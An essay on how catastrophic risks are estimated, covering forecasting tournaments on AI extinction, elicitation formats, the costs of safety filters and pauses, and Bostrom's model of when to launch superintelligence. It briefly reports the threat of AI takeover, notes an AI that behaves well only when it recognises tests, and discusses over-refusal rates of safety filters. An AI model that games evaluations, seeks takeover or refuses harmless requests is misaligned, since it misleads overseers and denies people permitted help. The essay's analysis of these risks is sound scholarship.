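Experts sometimes calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is far too small to worry about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then:

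*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Suppose a safety report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument contributes one in a million to the total risk, while the case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

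An error rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction.

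Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that a particle collider might create something that destroys the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider in New York State below two in a billion a year, using an argument with around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and got an even lower risk. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was stronger because it had several largely separate arguments, so if one failed, another could still hold.

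The weak point in the calculation is that nobody knows how to measure the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk is only two in a billion. Some critics worry that the reasoning could forbid anything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems as dangerous as dropping it, so the two risks cancel.

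An estimate of one in a million for this catastrophe therefore looks a thousand times too high compared with the report's figure, but it may be about right once the benchmark allows for mistakes in the report. This allowance matters little for road deaths or vaccine side effects, where the benchmark comes mainly from counting cases.

### The value of waiting for information

When a step is hard to undo and better evidence is coming, a short delay can be better than acting on the best guess. This applies both to precautions, such as mass vaccination, and to risky new activities. Economists have studied the problem since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own.

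Let *q* be the chance that the step will prove right, *C* the harm from taking it when it is wrong, and *D* the loss from taking it late when it is right. If the delay will settle the question, waiting is better when

*(1 − q)·C > q·D*

The 1976 swine flu campaign shows how much depends on *D*. After a new flu strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, one adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The CDC director and some colleagues rejected this because distribution would take too long. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign over cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Hansen and Tickner report that it struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million others, and that 6 of the first 107 reported patients died. At those rates, vaccinating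 all 200 million Americans would have caused very roughly 50 to 100 deaths.

The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. If storing the vaccine would have led to a tenth as many extra deaths in a new pandemic, *D* is 7,000, and waiting was better only if the chance of a pandemic was below about 1%. If faster distribution would have reduced *D* to 100, waiting was better unless the chance was above a threshold somewhere between a third and a half. The calculation uses side effects that nobody knew about when the campaign began, but it supports Hansen and Tickner's view that the decision was not obviously wrong.

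Waiting is also useless if the evidence can't be gathered in time or won't change the decision. Before the campaign began, British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The campaign's scientists knew of this result and went ahead. That may have been reasonable, since six volunteers could not show what the virus would do to millions of old or sick people. But a delay that produced only studies like this one would have been of little use.

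Finally, a delay has to end, so officials should decide in advance what evidence they are waiting for and what they will do if it doesn't come. Japan's health ministry failed to do this with the HPV vaccine.

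## Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views, and that millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, lists estimates of 10% to 20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In November Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

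People often overestimate rare dangers, but that alone does not justify lowering these estimates. Calculating how much to lower them would require a benchmark, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to provide one. Christiano also denies that the danger is rare. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so anyone who lowers the estimates for that reason has already assumed that the true chance is small.

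Waiting to see whether humanity survives would do little to show which estimates are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.38%. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If it survived, that would favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03, because the two forecasters gave survival a 97% and a 99.62% chance.

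### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Both of those figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. These were their median estimates for 2100:

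| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2% | 12% |

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains how the organizers tried to get participants to take the task seriously. They set aside money to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes to people whose teammates found their arguments most useful. The promise of $10 in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for the long-range questions the organizers also paid people for correctly predicting what superforecasters and other experts would say. The table shows participants' own beliefs, for which they were not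 paid.

Months of argument changed few minds. At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. By the end, the gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger thinks the debate may have caused the change, but news reports at the time about work on AI safety may also have contributed.

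Neither group was a random sample, and about half of the experts dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many of these fears about AI first developed, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts never signed up, because they were too busy working on the dangers. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting, so those who took part may have been unusually worried.

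Some of the results suggest bias among the most worried participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These proponents also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that people search for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome won't be known in time to embarrass them.

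The extreme long-range forecasts could also have an innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly for a few years and then very fast would agree with a skeptic about the near future and disagree about 2100. Karger similarly notes in the interview that a flat line and the start of an exponential curve are hard to tell apart.

The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, adds that participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is close to the median will therefore easily predict the median, whether or not it is right.

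### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures are between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then went back to the same people with a list of about ten known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. This time people answered by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median answer for AI-caused extinction was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%. For extinction from any cause, it was 1 in 15 million.

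The respondents had learned nothing new about AI between the two surveys. Their answers depended mostly on the elicitation format, which is how a probability question is presented, including any examples. The answers are therefore unstable, but this doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

One good reason to distrust the percentages is that a person who means "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2% without considering anything smaller. In Karger's paraphrase of an interview, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that an optimist would put the risk from AI low. When asked if that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

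But the examples may have anchored people too low. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case the researchers' choice of examples determined their answers. Asking people a second time may also have suggested to them that their first answers were wrong.

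The model that Landy and colleagues applied to population shares shows how large this effect could be. Someone might have information about AI that points to a 1% chance of extinction, and give equal weight to whatever probability seems typical. They would then answer about 9% if 50% seems typical, but about 1 in 10,000 if the examples make one in a million seem typical.

An answer of 1 in 30 million also implies great confidence. Taken literally, it means a random newborn is three times as likely to become president as AI is to kill everyone by 2100. Few arguments about a new technology can support a number that small, because the chance that the argument is wrong is usually much larger.

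Relevant examples can improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning, which was close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. Lightning is similar enough to bee stings to be a useful guide, but no item on the list given to the college graduates resembled the extinction of humanity by a new technology.

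When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not taken the obvious next step of trying both formats on superforecasters and experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's results, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If the second format lowered the experts' median a hundredfold instead of 600,000-fold, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 3,300.

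The tournament's background material on AI risk may also have anchored the experts in the other direction. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

The public survey had introduced both the "1 in X" format and examples of rare events, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a way to test them separately. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see "1 in X" with common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group gave tiny estimates, that would suggest the examples were responsible rather than the format. Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov has been testing formats on questions with known answers, so that he can measure accuracy. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others, but a format that works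 for questions about lightning may not work for questions about AI.

### Scoring the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

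| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters' low estimates of the danger may therefore rest partly on an expectation of slow progress that has already proved wrong. The four questions are closely related, though, so getting them wrong is more like one mistake than four independent ones.

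Experts have continued to expect progress to take longer than it did. In 2025, the median expert in the institute's new survey of AI experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Live Science reported that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

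Yet the scores do not show that the pessimists were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple assumption that nothing would change. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies. For example, equipment that removes carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert had predicted 0.60 million. Most importantly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their estimates of long-range risks.

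In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite camps to find out why they disagreed. Each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though Karger thinks they mostly understood each other's arguments. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer. They expected the answer to the best one to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

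The two groups agreed on more than those figures suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next 1,000 years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. The skeptics did not consider AI catastrophe a rare danger in the long run, but they expected any catastrophe to come much later, which would leave people more time to prevent it.

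### Newer expert panels

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer estimates from the expert panel, collected in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. It described two possible futures. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

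| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

By the experts' estimates, someone who has underestimated the speed of AI progress should raise their estimate of the danger, by a factor of about five for 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of how much AI will change society by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs about twice as much as experts did.

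The 10% estimate that assumes rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that experts gave in 2022 for a similar catastrophe. The panels aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 tournament recruited many specialists in existential risk, while the new panel includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

In other surveys, experts have given estimates of several percent or more. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the average to 16.2%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The experts rated the risks anonymously in three rounds and could revise their answers after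 reading other people's reasoning (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*).

The format may partly explain that last result. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers do not necessarily imply a total that high. But people who judge many dangers one at a time may give each a few percent without checking the combined chance.

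### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They made their case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which their publication, Normal Tech, reissued in October 2026 because the numbers had become so prominent in public debate. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic:

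- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinct animals and industrial accidents reveal almost nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **A theory.** Physics helps astronomers to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, but no theory of comparable reliability predicts what AI and the people who use it will do.
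- **Personal judgment.** A forecaster can still give a number without past cases or a theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a number may be nothing more than a guess.

They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Their objection is partly about democracy. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it deprives people of models they could have used, and it owes them a better justification than a number they have no reason to accept.

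Before the tournament began, its organizers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk because feedback comes slowly.

Karger defends the numbers by arguing that nobody can avoid making forecasts. Legislators assume AI risk is small when they ignore it and large when they want strict controls. Stating a number lets other people see the assumption and challenge it. The political scientist behind Hegemon also accepts the percentages, as long as everyone understands that they express a person's confidence and are not like the odds in a lottery.

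Judgments about the distant future can also have some value. *Long range subjective probability* scored geopolitical forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. This only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because several countries had already built nuclear weapons and forecasters could learn from those cases.

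Karger recommends testing whether a decision changes when the estimate does. For example, in a world of 8 billion people, a policy that removed a tenth of the risk of AI-caused extinction would prevent an average of 24 million deaths at the experts' estimate of 3%, about 3 million at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and about 27 at the public's second answer of 1 in 30 million. If the policy itself caused 1,000 deaths, it would be worthwhile on either of the tournament's estimates but not on the public's second answer, so the decision would depend on the elicitation format and not on the dispute between experts and superforecasters.

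The example also illustrates a complaint in Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other looks acceptable, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This is a reason to examine closely both the probability of extinction and the assumption that the policy would remove a tenth of the risk, which may be just as uncertain.

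Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has validated these estimates, and a government that quotes 3% as if it were a measurement would mislead people. But unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. A government that rejects them is as uncertain as before and still has to decide what to do.

### Comparisons with flying and nuclear power

Some skeptics think AI fits a familiar pattern of exaggerated fear. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz quote James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". His example was the fear of flying. AI is new, few people understand it, and people do not feel in control of it.

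If that were the main reason for the high estimates, people who know AI well would probably be less worried than the public. On at least one question, they are more worried. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Such an event is much smaller than extinction, though, and the public's answers about extinction depend heavily on the format.

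Experts also have biases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) points out that AI researchers may give higher estimates because they understand the technical difficulties. But people who think the technology is very dangerous may avoid careers in it, which would make the average researcher too optimistic. Nate Soares is president of a research institute that campaigns against superintelligent AI, so he is not neutral, but both effects are plausible.

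Lack of control also means something different in flying than in an AI takeover. An airline passenger has no control over the plane, but the pilots do, so the passenger's feeling is a poor guide to the danger. People who fear an AI takeover think that nobody will be in control. If they are right, the lack of control is the danger itself, so it isn't a reason to discount their fear.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal compares AI with nuclear power and environmental threats. Its two writers have spent much of their careers arguing that the environmental movement exaggerates the dangers of technology. They have learned to ask exactly how a catastrophe would happen, and they usually find that the new danger looks much like an old one. They expect harm from AI to come mainly from people who misuse it, and they think fear of extinction distracts from more plausible catastrophes.

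They cite, for example, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. According to Breakthrough Journal, RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The authors reasonably object that extinction is the wrong threshold if it leads anyone to set aside a disaster that large. This argument is about which catastrophes to prevent, though, and gives no reason to think catastrophes are unlikely. The expert panel's question about the death of 10% of humanity would include such a war if AI caused it.

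*After Revelatory Environmentalism*, in the same journal, notes that many predictions of environmental doom have failed and that this has done little to discourage new ones. This record is a good reason to ask for detailed arguments, but it can't show that the next prediction will fail.

The comparison with nuclear power also depends on records that do not exist for superintelligent AI, which nobody has yet operated. Critics of Germany's reactor closures can cite decades of reactor operation and estimates of deaths from coal smoke.

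Nuclear weapons may be a better comparison. Hegemon describes the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who argued that nuclear weapons, climate catastrophe and AI are all man-made threats that make each country's survival depend on what other countries do. But the lessons of nuclear weapons may not apply to AI, because governments have relied on deterrence to prevent nuclear war, and it is unclear whether anyone could deter an AI.

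Homeland Security News Wire uses a different episode, from 1942, when scientists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article concludes that people who make extraordinary claims about AI owe the public extraordinary evidence. But the physicists looked for good evidence that the atmosphere would not burn, and found it before the test, instead of waiting for someone to prove that it would. By that standard, AI companies should have to show that a new system is safe, and they have no calculation comparable to Bethe's.

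### How warnings change opinion

Hearing a warning can raise people's estimates within about an hour. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

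Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only move in large jumps. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The talk may have misled people who knew too little to resist it, or it may have taught them something the others already knew. There is no benchmark that would distinguish these explanations. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt some pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously.

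The audience was unusual, since people who choose to attend a talk with that title are probably worried already. The format also makes their answers hard to compare with those from other surveys. The lowest range was "under 5%", which the researchers treated as 2.5%, so an estimate of 1 in 30 million would have counted the same as one of 3%.

Larger experiments have tested whether such warnings distract people from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, while others covered its benefits or present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. According to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), the headlines about catastrophe made readers more afraid of catastrophe,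 but they remained much more worried about present harms.

The experiments are evidence against the fear that talk of extinction makes people less concerned about bias or lost jobs, at least among people who have just read a few headlines. They took place well before the public alarm of September 2026, which was far more intense.

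## What slowing or restricting AI would cost

A company or government that fears a catastrophe from AI can filter out dangerous uses, test a model before release, delay its work by a few weeks or stop for years. Any of these can do harm of its own, by taking useful tools away from people or by postponing the benefits better AI could bring them. Researchers have measured some of the harm filters do, but estimates of the harm from a long halt are projections that depend mostly on how much good a far more capable AI would do.

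### Filters on dangerous uses

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot wanted to reduce this ability, but people who defend computer systems use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. The score doesn't measure how much their work suffers. The benefit is also uncertain, because even after the filtering the new model is far better at hacking than the previous one, which scored 33%.

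Companies can also filter users' requests and the model's answers, but these filters can raise false alarms by blocking harmless requests. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, such filters cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help from 86% to 4.4%. The model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, a difference small enough to be chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a newer version refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

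Other tests find many more mistaken refusals because they use prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they exaggerate how often an ordinary user gets refused. Neither kind of test measures how much harm a refusal does, which can range from a student having to rephrase a question to a biologist working on a vaccine losing access to the best tool for the job.

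### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with safety progress. No single incident prompted the delay. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company is moving technical staff to safety work and making its models harder to steal. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

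Amodei called the delays "costly", but a cost to Anthropic doesn't necessarily harm the public. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, though other news may have contributed.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This is plausible because other companies are still training models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. The benefits of better AI would presumably be delayed by only a few days too. The delay could be worth much more than those lost days if the staff who moved to safety work make the next model safer.

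Amodei also wants governments to require tests by public agencies or licensed organizations. The harm from such a rule would depend on how long the tests took and how often they held back a safe model, and there is no data yet for measuring either.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. But his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people now alive might rationally accept a large risk of extinction to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Bostrom compares developing it to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

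Bostrom's argument has two main premises. The first is that only people now alive count; he leaves future generations for another analysis. The second is that success would bring very long lives, because AI would develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year in rich countries. If that rate never rose, the average person would live about another 1,400 years (1/0.0007). Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left.

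Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Compared with never launching it, the gamble raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a 20% risk, for example, people would have an average of 1,120 years ahead of them instead of 40. If success raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

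An earlier model gave a much lower figure. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

### How long to wait

The 97% threshold applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If research makes AI safer over time, people may do better to wait. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch kills everyone and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and *m₁* the rate afterward, 0.07%. In Bostrom's basic model, it is worth waiting longer as long as

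*r·P > m₀·(1 − P) − m₁*

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit for the time lived while waiting. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the left side is about 2.1 percentage points a year and the right side about 1.9. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and after eight months it no longer is. Bostrom calculates these waiting times:

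| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waits are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and can also be short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, since most of the 1,400 years are far away. If they value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years.

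The model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would kill 200 million of the world's 8 billion people annually, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The assumed rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. If *m₀* is 0.8%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but it is still much longer than eight months, even for someone who accepts all of Bostrom's values.

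### A late pause and a badly run one

Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Researchers can study only weaker systems until developers build superintelligence. If developers then wait before releasing it, researchers can examine the system itself and use it to help with their work. One version of the model therefore assumes that, during this period, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. These rates cut the risk by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

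In this version, the best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. After the 1.3-year pause, the chance that everyone dies would still be about 10% if it had started at 20%, and 26% if it had started at 50%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then being ready to slow down.

In another version of the model, developers don't know the risk and learn about it from tests. Testing lengthens the average wait before launch in some scenarios and shortens it in others, where good results let developers launch sooner. In one scenario, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The model assumes that a riskier system is more likely to fail each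 test, which would not be true of an AI that recognized tests and behaved well only during them.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development could move to countries that take fewer precautions, or to the military if a ban exempts national security. Computer chips would keep improving, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, much as Japan's temporary halt to recommending the HPV vaccine lasted more than eight years.

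Some kinds of pause carry less of this danger. Bostrom thinks it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's delay is similar, though it comes before superintelligence exists. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which leaves little time for such a pause.

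### Objections to the model

Leaving out future generations greatly changes the result. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader calculated how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone born later. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still live another 1,008 years on average, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom's own 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

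The 1,400 years are an assumption too, and Bostrom conceded in the discussion that the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily". If people could live for a million years, the eight-month wait would shrink only to about five months. But if success added just 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a wait of about 11 years. The result also depends on the assumption that everyone benefits. Another reader pointed out that if only about 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives, the world's average life expectancy would barely change.

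A footnote in the paper allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, which raises a further objection. On that reading, the simple model would also favor killing 97% of people with certainty so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet a 97% chance that everyone dies is arguably worse, because killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could have children.

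Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that the later versions add other considerations. This is fair, but the later versions still favor launching at risks of 10% or 26%. He also argued that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. That argument is weaker when a company launches a system it believes has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because the company is doing more than allowing progress.

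The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model also ignores what living people want. Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and in *Full speed ahead!* he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, most people would have no say in whether to take this risk. Häggström thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

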